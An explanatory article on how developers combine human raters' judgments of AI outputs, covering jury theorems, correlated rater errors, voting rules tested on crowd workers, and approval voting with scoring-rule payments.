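# How panels of human raters choose among AI outputs and policies

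## What a panel of raters can know that one rater cannot

Companies that build AI systems regularly ask people to judge their outputs. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) reads two or more answers from a chatbot and reports which is best, or tries two versions of the chatbot and reports which one to keep. Developers usually want several raters because people notice different things, and they then need a way to combine the judgements into one choice. Much of the theory for this comes from work on juries and elections that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785.

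Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine a child may take, and the developer is choosing between two answers. Answer A gives the correct dose in two dry sentences. Answer B gives twice that dose in a warm, well-organised reply with advice about fluids and rest. Five raters each pick one answer. Only one of them, a pharmacist, knows the correct dose, so the other four judge by what they can see.

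The two answers are the *candidates*. In other panels the candidates are whole models, or policies (versions of an AI system, seen as rules that map each input to an output). A *private signal* is something one rater has noticed or knows about the candidates that the others may not, such as the pharmacist's knowledge. The other four raters have private signals too, though weak ones on this question. A *report* is what a rater submits, here a single choice. It doesn't include the rater's reasons, so the pharmacist's vote for A counts as much as a vote for A from someone who likes short answers. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the reports into one choice, here a simple majority. *Selection accuracy* is the probability that the chosen candidate is the best one by the standard the panel is meant to track, here whether the dose is right.

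Suppose the pharmacist is always right and the other four are guessing. The majority then picks A whenever at least two of the four guess A, which happens 69% of the time. If B's polish misleads the four, so that each picks A only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 52%. The pharmacist alone would always be right, but the developer usually doesn't know which of the five is the pharmacist, and on the next question someone else may be the one who knows. The realistic alternative to the panel is one rater picked at random, who would be right 60% of the time if the four are guessing. The panel's advantage over that rater is modest and depends on how accurate the other four are.

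The largest use of rater panels is to produce training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare outputs, and their comparisons train a scoring model, which then steers the AI system towards outputs that people prefer. Public leaderboards use volunteers' votes to rank competing models. Before a release, a company may also ask testers whether the new version is better than the one already in use.

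### The jury theorem

Condorcet worked out the case where everyone on the panel is equally good. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern statement. There are two candidates and one of them is correct. Each of $n$ raters is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the raters are right or wrong independently of each other. With $n$ odd, the probability that the majority is right is

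$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The theorem is that $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1. The reports behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and as the number of tosses grows, the wrong side becomes less likely to come up in most of them.

If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, nearly fourteen percentage points better than any one of them. That figure is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four are right (36.0%) and all five are right (16.8%). The majority would be right 78.4% of the time with three such raters, 90.1% with nine and 93.8% with thirteen, so each additional pair of raters improves accuracy by less than the pair before it.

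By the same formula, the majority is less accurate than a single rater when $p$ is below one half. If B's polish lowers each of the five raters' accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. So whether a bigger panel helps depends on the question, and a group that is competent on average can still be below one half on a particular kind of question.

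With more than two candidates, a panel can find the best one even if each rater names it less than half the time. *Jury Theorems* cites a result by List and Goodin for plurality, the rule that picks the candidate most often named first. If raters are independent and equally competent, a very large panel will find the best candidate as long as each rater names it more often than any single rival. With four candidates, it would be enough for each rater to name the best one 30% of the time and each of the others a little over 23%. However, the result holds in the limit as the panel grows, and a panel of five would gain little from so small an edge.

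All of this also assumes that raters report what they believe, but a rater who considers when one vote would change the outcome may have reason not to.

The figure of 83.7% describes the panel before anyone has voted. Once the votes are in, the developer knows more. Say three raters choose A and two choose B, and beforehand either answer was equally likely to be right. If A is right, the probability of exactly those five reports is $p^3(1-p)^2$. If B is right, it is $p^2(1-p)^3$. Most of the factors cancel, and the odds in favour of A are $p$ to $1-p$, the same as if one rater had spoken. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula. When the winner leads by $d$ votes, the majority is right with probability

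$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}.$$

For five independent raters at 70%, it works out as follows.

| Vote | How often it occurs | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% |

The most common result therefore justifies no more confidence than a single rater would. For raters of a given accuracy, confidence depends on the margin of votes, not the size of the panel. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8–6. The majority is right with probability 84.5%, the same as when two advisers agree. A developer who records only the winner can't tell a near-certain choice from a doubtful one.

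A panel can split even when nothing has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers disagree with the majority in about 61% of cases.

### Errors that raters share

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and keeping raters apart does not guarantee it. As *Jury Theorems* explains, people who never speak to each other are still influenced by common causes: the same evidence, the same concepts and methods, even the same noise or heat in the room. Four raters who look up the dose on the same out-of-date web page will make the same mistake even in separate rooms, and so will four raters who share a weakness for well-organised replies.

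The usual way to measure the damage starts from the average correlation $r$ between raters' errors. It is 0 when one rater's mistakes carry no information about another's, and 1 when they always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes on a panel of $n$ as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

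For an independent panel of $m$ raters the variance is just $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the number of independent raters whose vote share would be equally steady:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This is the effective number of votes. Nine raters with $r=0.4$ are worth $9/4.2$, or about 2.1 independent votes. Five raters with the same correlation are worth about 1.9, so the last four add only about 0.2 of a vote. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the formula by the same matching of variances and notes that, at a correlation of only 0.1, a committee of a thousand is about as steady as ten independent voters.

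The ceiling comes from questions that most raters get wrong. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up 80% of the total, but only 30% of the time on the rest, which are traps (a fluent answer with a wrong dose, say). Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 83.7% of the time. Here the errors have a correlation of only about 0.19, but that is enough to lower the figure to 78.6%. Accuracy peaks at 80.7% with thirteen raters, then falls back towards 80%, because a very large panel gets practically every ordinary question right and every trap wrong. Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help with the traps, so the panel needs people who don't fall for them.

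*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula for the effective number of votes describes the averaging of standardised errors, not the accuracy of a majority. Sasahara and colleagues construct a case where the two differ. Three advisers are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on half the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none are right on the remaining 20%. Their correlation is about 0.52, which gives roughly one and a half effective votes, yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% of three independent advisers. The majority does this well because there are no questions on which exactly two advisers are wrong. Such patterns are probably rare in practice, but they are a reason to measure a panel's accuracy directly wherever somebody knows the right answers.

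*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly panel members' errors were correlated, though its panel consisted of AI models rather than people. Nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Using a simulation, Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

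The most useful figure for anyone reading a panel's votes may be the error rate when the panel is unanimous. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, where independence would predict about 0.02%. The formula for vote margins therefore greatly overstates the reliability of a panel with shared errors, and overstates it most when the vote looks most convincing. Kohli also had the models choose the better of two responses, which is closer to a rater's ordinary work. The effective number of votes was again about two, and the panel (92.7%) did worse than its best member (95.5%).

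A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, again AI models, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. That panel still outperformed every individual judge in it. The two studies differ on how much model family affects the variety of errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors were much more closely correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34). In Kohli's panel the gap was small, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different developers. Recruiting judges with different origins is a sensible way to seek different errors, but whether their errors actually differ has to be checked.

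It is unclear how far this carries over to people. Kohli gives a figure of 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, but it is based on ten labels per item, drawn at random from the pooled labels of all 100 people. It doesn't follow particular people from item to item, and the correct answers come from the same pool. We can learn little from this about five raters who have read the same instruction sheet and had the same training.

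Medicine has better evidence on human panels because the correct diagnosis often becomes known later. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms into one decision on whether to call the patient back. Majority voting and two other rules all caught more of the patients with cancer than single radiologists did and, according to the study's subtitle, also outperformed the best radiologist. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* found that pooled diagnoses grew more accurate as groups grew, across several specialties and with no discussion among the doctors. Radiologists presumably share textbooks and blind spots too, so pooling can help even when raters' errors are somewhat correlated. But these doctors are experts, each well above chance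 on the question they were asked, so the results may not apply to a panel of one pharmacist and four people guessing.

### What standard the panel tracks

Jury theorems require a correct answer that does not depend on who votes or how anyone counts the votes. The dose example has such an answer, but it is less clear that many of the other questions developers ask raters do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater might play and argues that developers often fail to notice which one they have in mind.

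In one role, *extension*, the rater stands in for the designers and answers as they would if they had the time. A designer who disagrees with such a rater has no reason to defer to the rater's judgement. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and it counted against a labeller to agree with them less than 75% of the time.

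A rater in the role of *evidence* supplies information that the designers lack, so a disagreement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The information may be about a plain fact, such as whether a chatbot has the medication dosage right (Coyne's example), or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne reads Anthropic's early RLHF work, also from 2022, as a case of evidence, because the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

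When raters have *authority*, their decision settles the matter because they are a representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to respect what they decide. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

Selection accuracy has a clear meaning in the first two roles, extension and evidence. When raters extend the designers' judgment, the best candidate is the one the designers would have picked, and they can check this by judging a sample themselves. When raters provide evidence about facts, the best candidate is the factually correct one, and Coyne accepts that a majority vote is defensible there on Condorcet's grounds. When they provide evidence about a community's views, the goal is to estimate how opinion divides. A 60–40 split among raters may then be an accurate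 finding, and reducing it to a single winner discards part of it. When raters have authority, their vote determines which choice is right, so it can't be inaccurate. One can still ask whether the sample voted as the whole public would have, but that question treats the raters as evidence again.

The same pair of answers can raise all three questions. Whether A's dose is correct is a matter of fact. Whether its dry tone suits the product is for the company to decide. Whether a chatbot should give parents doses at all is arguably a question for the public. A rater who must pick "the better answer" has to guess which question the developer means, and two raters who guess differently can disagree even if both are well informed. Coyne finds this vagueness in InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and suspects that it explains some of the low agreement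 between annotators across the field. If so, part of what developers treat as noise comes from people answering different questions, and adding raters won't average it away. Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate judgements and handling each according to its role. That costs more and doesn't settle how to weigh the separate results.

### How raters differ from voters

Much of the theory comes from elections, so it matters where rater panels differ from them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two.

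Unlike a candidate in an election, who can't choose the voters, a developer chooses its raters and can dismiss them. The raters it chooses may not resemble the people who will use the system. If it dismisses those who disagree with its own staff, as makes sense for extension, the remaining raters will tend to share the staff's mistakes. On a question like the dose, that raises the correlation between raters' errors, which is the correlation the developer should most want to keep low.

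Unlike voters, who live with the result, paid raters may never use the product and earn the same whichever answer wins, so they have little incentive to influence the outcome or to get it right. Voting theorists care a great deal about whether a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing when there are very many candidates and the goal is a scoring rule rather than a single winner. They name poor incentives, incomplete directions and cognitive biases as perhaps more common problems. A hurried rater who always prefers the longer answer isn't trying to manipulate the result, but if many raters do this, their errors will be correlated.

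Standard voting theory and RLHF differ most in how much each person sees. In standard voting theory, every voter ranks every candidate. In RLHF, the candidates are all possible prompts paired with all possible responses. Each rater sees a tiny sample of them, and only a few raters see any given candidate, with no guarantee as to which raters. The developer therefore wants a scoring model that can also judge answers no rater has seen.

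In the example of the child's medicine, there may therefore be no panel of five. If the pair of answers goes to one of the five raters at random, the pharmacist sees it one time in five, and selection accuracy on that pair is 60%, the figure for a single random rater. Any pooling then happens across different questions, inside the scoring model, which can correct a wrong report about this dose only if other raters got similar questions right.

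## Ranking puzzles and dot pictures: four voting rules tested on crowd workers

A majority vote is the obvious way to combine raters' choices between two candidates. When there are three or more, raters can rank them, and there are many reasonable rules for choosing a winner from the rankings. Finding out which rule picks the best candidate most often requires testing them on questions with known answers.

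Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, compared four voting rules using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. One practical use they had in mind was the online game EteRNA, where players submit designs for RNA molecules and vote on which ones a laboratory should synthesise. Voting theory predicts which rule should do best in such cases, and the experiment tested those predictions.

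### Four ways to count the same rankings

Suppose five raters rank four answers from a chatbot, W, X, Y and Z.

| Number of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 1 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 1 | Y, X, Z, W |
| 1 | Z, X, Y, W |

*Plurality* counts first places only. W has two and the others have one each, so W wins.

The *Borda count* gives a candidate one point for each rival that a rater ranks below it, so with four candidates a first place earns three points and a last place none. X gets 11 points, Y gets 8, W gets 6 and Z gets 5. X wins because every rater ranked it first or second, while three of the five ranked W last.

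*Maximin* looks at each candidate's worst head-to-head result. Three raters prefer X to W, and four prefer X to Y and to Z, so X scores 3. Only two raters prefer W to any given rival, so W scores 2. Y and Z score 1 each, because only one rater prefers either of them to X. (X is also the Condorcet winner, the candidate that a majority prefers to each rival taken singly.)

The *Kemeny rule* picks the order with the smallest total distance from the raters' rankings. The distance between two rankings, called the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The order X, Y, Z, W disagrees with the five raters on 9 pairs in total, and no other order has a smaller total.

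| Rule | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Plurality | W, then X, Y and Z tied |
| Borda | X, Y, W, Z |
| Maximin | X, W, then Y and Z tied |
| Kemeny | X, Y, Z, W |

W comes first, third, second or last, depending on the rule. The rankings alone don't show which result is right, because that depends on how raters make mistakes.

### Voting rules as estimates of a true order

Condorcet assumed that the candidates have a true order and that each rater's ranking is an imperfect reading of it. In his model, a rater compares every pair of candidates and gets each pair right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. If the answers contradict each other (W over X, X over Y, Y over W), the rater starts again. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. The probability that a rater submits a particular ranking depends only on $d$, the number of pairs it gets wrong:

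$$\Pr(\text{ranking})=\frac{\varphi^{d}}{Z},\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\varphi$ is below 1, each further mistake makes a ranking less likely.

Raters are independent in this model, so the probability of a whole set of rankings is the product of such terms, and the exponents add up. The observed rankings are therefore most probable if the true order is the one with the fewest total disagreements, which is the Kemeny order. This makes the Kemeny order the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true order. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with this rule for finding the most likely ranking. In the example, the order W, X, Y, Z disagrees with the raters on 12 pairs and the Kemeny order on 9. If $p$ is 0.6, the Kemeny order makes the five rankings $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, times as probable.

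A developer who will release only one answer needs only the answer most likely to be best, which may not come first in the most likely ranking. To find it, one adds up, for each answer, the probabilities of the data under all the rankings that put that answer first, then picks the answer with the highest total. Young showed that when raters are barely better than chance, this is the Borda winner.

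The reason is that when $\varphi$ is just below 1, $\varphi^{d}$ is close to $1-d(1-\varphi)$, so adding up the probabilities amounts to adding up disagreements. Of all the orders that put X first, half rank any two other candidates one way and half the other way, so those pairs contribute the same total whichever candidate X is. The totals therefore differ only in the number of times a rater has put some rival above X. The candidate with the fewest such defeats has the highest Borda count.

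In the example, if $p$ is 0.6 and every order is equally likely beforehand, X has a 63% chance of being the best answer, Y 19%, W 12% and Z 6%. Borda ranks the answers in this same order, but plurality picks W, which is only the third most likely to be the best.

Borda and Kemeny can also disagree about the winner. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, give an example with eleven voters and three candidates. Four voters rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, three rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. Six of the eleven prefer A to B and six prefer A to C, so Kemeny picks A. Borda picks B, by 14 points to 12. Under Condorcet's model, B is more likely to be the best candidate if $p$ is below about 0.61, and A is more likely if $p$ is higher. So even a developer who is sure of the model needs some idea of how accurate the raters are.

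Other models lead to other rules. In the Thurstone model, based on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 work, each candidate has a true value. A rater perceives that value plus a normally distributed random error, and ranks the candidates by perceived value. Raters therefore confuse two candidates more often when their true values are close.

One can also start from the rule and ask what kind of noise would justify it. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) shows that some common rules are not maximum-likelihood estimators under any model with independent votes. According to the summary in *Objective Social Choice* (Pitis and Zhang, 2020), all rules that award points by position, including plurality and Borda, are maximum-likelihood estimators under some such model. Plurality is the best estimate of the winner if each rater either recognises the best candidate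 or places it at random, since only first places then carry information about it. Conitzer also shows that if votes may depend on each other, every voting rule is the best estimate under some model. Choosing a rule therefore requires evidence about how raters actually err.

### What the models predicted

Mao and colleagues first simulated both models, with 100,000 panels of ten raters ranking four candidates at each noise level. Besides the four rules, they tested a statistical procedure that fits the Thurstone model to the rankings. They counted how often each method failed to put the best candidate first and how many pairs it misordered.

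Plurality was consistently the worst at picking the winner under both kinds of noise. In Condorcet's model with $p$ at 0.6, a rater puts the best of four candidates first 42% of the time and the second-best 28%. Among ten raters, that is about four votes to three, a lead that chance easily reverses. Plurality also ignores the further evidence in the lower places of the rankings.

Borda was almost always the best of the four simple rules. Kemeny did slightly better only under Condorcet's noise with $p$ above 0.6. At higher levels of noise, Borda put fewer pairs in the wrong order than Kemeny did. Kemeny is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the order, which maximises the chance of getting the entire order right but does not always minimise the average number of mistakes.

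Plurality and maximin were both poor at recovering the full order, and plurality's disadvantage grows quickly with the number of candidates. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, under Condorcet's noise, no rule needs fewer rankings than Kemeny to recover the true order with a given reliability, and that the number Kemeny needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For Borda, they prove an upper limit that grows a little faster than the square of the number of candidates. The number plurality needs grows exponentially, because plurality can separate the two worst candidates only if some raters put one of them first. With twenty candidates and $p$ at 0.6, a rater puts the nineteenth-best first about once in 4,400 rankings.

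These results concern the full order. Caragiannis and colleagues mention a separate analysis by Chierichetti and Kleinberg, where the goal is to find a single correct candidate and plurality appears to be not far from the best possible rule.

### The experiment

For the experiment with people, Mao and colleagues needed tasks with a true order and an adjustable level of difficulty. They chose two.

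An 8-puzzle is a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. Workers saw four scrambled puzzles and ranked them by the minimum number of moves needed to solve each, which a search algorithm can calculate exactly. The four puzzles were 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves from the solution at the easiest level, and 11, 14, 17 and 20 at the hardest.

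In the other task, workers ordered four pictures from fewest dots to most. Each picture had too many dots to count comfortably. The easiest sets had 200, 209, 218 and 227 dots, and the hardest had 200, 203, 206 and 209.

Each task had four levels of difficulty. At each level the researchers made 40 sets and collected about 20 rankings of every set, or 3,200 rankings per task. Around 1,300 workers took part and earned 10 cents per ranking. They had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, could do at most five rankings a day and never saw the same set twice. The four items appeared in random positions on a square grid, and workers dragged them into a row, so a careless worker couldn't accept a suggested order. The researchers drew panels of ten raters at random and applied every method to the same panels.

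### What the workers' rankings showed

All the methods made more mistakes on the harder levels, as intended. But their ranking at picking the winner was very different from their ranking in the simulations. Borda, which was expected to do well, was consistently among the methods with the most mistakes. Plurality did much better than predicted and was never the worst. The pattern was the same for puzzles and dots.

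The models did better at recovering the full order. Plurality and maximin again made clearly more mistakes than Borda, Kemeny and the Thurstone procedure, none of which was consistently best. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend Borda for producing a ranking, since it is simple and did as well as the far more complicated Thurstone procedure. For choosing a single winner, they think their data support plurality, which also costs less to run because each rater reports only one choice.

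Several of the differences between the rules in picking the winner were statistically significant at the 1% level. But the researchers drew all the panels at each level from the same 40 sets, so the panels overlapped and the tests may overstate the certainty. The pattern also appeared in two quite different tasks, which is more persuasive. Even so, the evidence supports only the modest conclusion that plurality isn't as poor a method as the models predict, and that using raters' full rankings doesn't always improve the choice of a winner.

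The implications for panels that judge chatbot answers are less clear. A worker can take in four dot pictures at a glance, but four long answers may take ten minutes to read. A tired rater may have a firm view only about the best one and come closer to guessing the lower places, which should hurt Borda more than plurality. On the other hand, a chatbot answer can be fluent but give the wrong dose of a drug, and the dot pictures had no equivalent. If most raters put such an answer first, plurality will choose it, whereas under Borda a few knowledgeable raters who put it last could still keep it from winning. Dot pictures also have a true order because the dots can be counted, but there may be no true order for a voting rule to recover when people disagree about what makes an answer good.

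### Why people's errors differed from the models

In Condorcet's model, every rater has the same accuracy, but the puzzle workers clearly differed. Most of them compared the puzzles in their heads and finished quickly. Some used pencil and paper or built a real puzzle and slid the pieces. Others added up how far each tile was from its proper place, and a few wrote programs that solved the puzzles and reported the exact number of moves. Mao and colleagues had expected this variety and chose the task partly because of it.

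They don't explain why it should help plurality in particular, but a small calculation suggests how it could. Take a panel with two experts, who know the exact order of four candidates, and three raters who guess at random. If ties are broken at random, plurality picks the best candidate 81% of the time. Borda picks it less than 73% of the time, because the second-best candidate alone outscores it 22% of the time and ties with it another 10%. Borda uses more of each ranking, so it also takes in more of the guessers' noise. An expert's ranking puts the best candidate one point ahead of the second-best under either rule, but a guesser's ranking can shift that gap by up to three points under Borda and at most one under plurality.

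The dot pictures are harder to explain. Looking longer helps little with them, so the researchers expected workers to be about equally accurate. The workers' comments seemed to confirm this, since nobody described a special method and many said they couldn't think of one. Yet the results departed from the models here too, which surprised Mao and colleagues. The published results don't settle why. Some workers may have arranged the pictures at random to collect their ten cents, which would produce the same mixture of good rankings and guesses. Or certain pictures may have looked fuller than they were to nearly everyone, so that raters shared their errors, which neither model allows for.

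### Rules for when nobody knows how raters err

If the models are unreliable, a rule that works under many kinds of noise would help. Caragiannis and colleagues show that plurality, Borda and Kemeny all recover the true order given enough raters, as long as rankings with fewer misordered pairs are always more common than rankings with more. This condition holds in Condorcet's model and many others. The result doesn't help much in choosing between the rules for a panel of ten, where they differ because the panel is small.

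The guarantee also fails under some kinds of noise that don't seem outlandish. *Modal Ranking* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) gives an example in which the true order is B, A, C. Of every nine raters, four report that order, three report A, B, C and two report A, C, B. The true order is the most common report, but five of the nine raters put A first. Plurality, Borda, Kemeny and maximin all choose A, and adding more raters of the same kind would only make this wrong result more certain.

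The rule that succeeds here, which the three researchers call the *modal ranking rule*, adopts the complete ranking that occurs most often. They prove that, within a very large family that includes nearly all the well-known rules, it is the only one that finds the true order under every noise model of a certain broad type. In these models, a ranking is more likely the closer it is to the truth by some measure of distance.

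The drawback is that this rule needs many raters. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so in a small panel every rater may submit a different ranking. Even under Condorcet's model with four candidates and $p$ at 0.6, a rater gets the whole order right only 12% of the time, and each of the three nearest wrong orders appears 8% of the time. Ten raters are too few to distinguish these frequencies reliably. The rule also assumes that the correct ranking is the most common one, so it would fail if something misled most raters into the same wrong ranking.

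Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, take an approach better suited to small panels. They assume nothing about the raters' mistakes except that their average size, measured for instance in misordered pairs, is at most some limit $t$. Any order whose average distance from the raters' rankings is at most $t$ could therefore be the true one. Their rule returns the order that minimizes the greatest distance to any of these candidates.

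In one of their examples, five raters rank three candidates, and the limit $t$ on average distance is 1.5 misordered pairs. Two raters choose the order ABC, and the other three choose ACB, BAC and CAB. Three of the six possible orders are within the limit: ABC (average distance 0.8), ACB (1.0) and BAC (1.4). The rule returns ABC, which is one misordered pair away from each of the other two. If the true order is within the limit, the result is at most $2t$ from it, whatever the number of raters.

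Procaccia and colleagues tested this rule on the puzzle and dot rankings from 2013. It recovered the full order more accurately than every established rule they compared it with, including the four in the original experiment and the modal ranking rule. They didn't report how often it picked the right winner, a measure on which plurality had done unexpectedly well.

The comparison also gave the new rule an advantage, because the researchers set $t$ to the raters' actual average error. They could calculate this only because they knew the true order. When they used a moderately high estimate instead, the rule still did better than the others, but when the estimate was too low, it sometimes no longer did best. A developer would have to estimate $t$ from earlier tasks or from the spread of the rankings, and would do better to guess too high than too low.

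## Letting raters approve several answers

In approval voting, raters tick every candidate they think could be the right one, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. This lets them express doubt, which they can't do if they may name only one candidate. They also don't have to rank all the candidates, a task that may lead them to fill the lower places with guesses.

Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, proposed this format for paid labelling work and designed a payment scheme for it. In their example, two workers label a photograph of a cheetah. One is sure it shows a cheetah or a leopard, the other that it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each can give only one answer, the first may choose leopard and the second jaguar, and the right label gets no votes. If they tick every animal they consider possible, cheetah gets two ticks, and leopard and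 jaguar get one each.

Approval voting can improve accuracy a lot when raters are unsure about different things. Suppose there are four possible labels, and each of five raters can rule out two of the three wrong ones, with the remaining wrong label varying at random from rater to rater. If each rater guesses between the two labels left, plurality finds the right one 67% of the time. If each rater ticks both, approval voting finds it 99% of the time, because the right label gets five ticks and a wrong one can at best tie with it. But if all five raters are unsure between cheetah and leopard, approval voting doesn't help, because both labels get five ticks and the panel has to pick between them at random.

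With only two candidates, ticking both amounts to abstaining. In the example of the child's medicine, the majority was right 69% of the time when the pharmacist's four colleagues guessed. If those four ticked both answers, the pharmacist's single tick would decide the vote and the panel would always be right. This works only if the four realise that they don't know the dose and have a reason to admit it.

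### Why ticking everything must cost something

A worker who earns a fixed sum per question can tick every option, which takes no thought and is certain to include the right answer. Shah and colleagues address this with *gold questions*, whose answers the organiser already knows. The organiser mixes these in at random, so workers can't tell which questions count, and bases pay on them alone.

The payment should then be a *strictly proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule sets a payment for every combination of report and correct answer. It is strictly proper if, given the worker's own beliefs about what is correct, a truthful report earns more on average than any other report. Here, a truthful report lists every option the worker thinks has any chance of being right.

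No payment can achieve this exactly. Take a single question with two options. Let $R$ be the pay for ticking one option and being right, $W$ the pay for ticking one and being wrong, and $T$ the pay for ticking both. A worker who is certain of the answer should tick only one option, so $R$ must be larger than $T$. A worker who gives the second option a probability $q$ expects $(1-q)R+qW$ from ticking only the first, and therefore prefers to tick both only if

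$$q>\frac{R-T}{R-W}.$$

The right-hand side is above zero, so a worker whose doubt is small enough will always earn more on average by ticking only the likelier option. Suppose the pay is 100 cents for one correct tick, nothing for a wrong one and 99 cents for ticking both. A worker who is 99.5% sure will then tick one option, because that earns 99.5 cents on average. If ticking both pays 99.9 cents instead, workers who are more than 99.9% sure will still tick only one.

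Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a worker gives each option a probability that is either zero or greater than some known threshold $\rho$. With $B$ options, $\rho$ must be below $1/B$, since a worker with no idea of the answer gives every option a probability of $1/B$ and should tick them all. To support the assumption, they cite psychological research suggesting that people can distinguish only about seven levels of most things. This research makes it plausible that beliefs are coarse, but it doesn't establish the value of $\rho$, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to measure.

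### The payment

The worker receives a guaranteed amount $m$ plus a bonus of up to $b$. If the worker's list contains the correct answer on every gold question, the payment is

$$m+b\,(1-\rho)^{e},$$

where $e$ is the number of wrong options ticked on the gold questions. If the correct answer is missing from even one of those lists, the worker receives only $m$.

Suppose each question has four options, there are two gold questions, the full bonus is 100 cents, and each extra tick reduces it by 20%.

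| Options ticked on the two gold questions | Bonus if both lists contain the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100 cents |
| 1 and 2 | 80 cents |
| 2 and 2 | 64 cents |
| 3 and 3 | 41 cents |
| 4 and 4 | 26 cents |

A worker who assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two options should tick both. Ticking only the likelier one gives a 70% chance of the full bonus for that question, whereas ticking both guarantees 80% of it. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the worker should tick only the likelier option, because a 90% chance of the full bonus is worth more than a guaranteed 80%. The deductions for different questions multiply, so the worker can decide each question separately as long as their beliefs about the questions are independent.

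The payment works in general for the same reason. Leaving out an option with a probability above 20% costs more than the deduction it avoids. Ticking an option the worker knows to be wrong costs 20% and gains nothing.

The worker with the 0.9 and 0.1 beliefs breaks the assumption about small beliefs, since 0.1 is neither zero nor above 0.2. Shah and colleagues show that the payment still leads such workers to go down the options from most to least likely and keep ticking as long as the next option makes up more than a fraction $\rho$ of the total probability ticked so far, including its own. With beliefs of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, a worker ticks only the first two, because the third would make up 0.15 of 0.9, or about 17%, which is too little. A developer can therefore use $\rho$ to set how serious a doubt must be before a worker reports it.

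A worker who ticks every answer still earns 26 cents, and no payment rule that rewards truthful lists can lower this without also cutting the full bonus. If an extra tick reduced the bonus by more than 20%, some worker would leave out an answer they thought had just over a 20% chance of being right. Six extra ticks can therefore lead to at most six successive deductions of 20%. Shah and colleagues prove that only their rule reaches this minimum payment.

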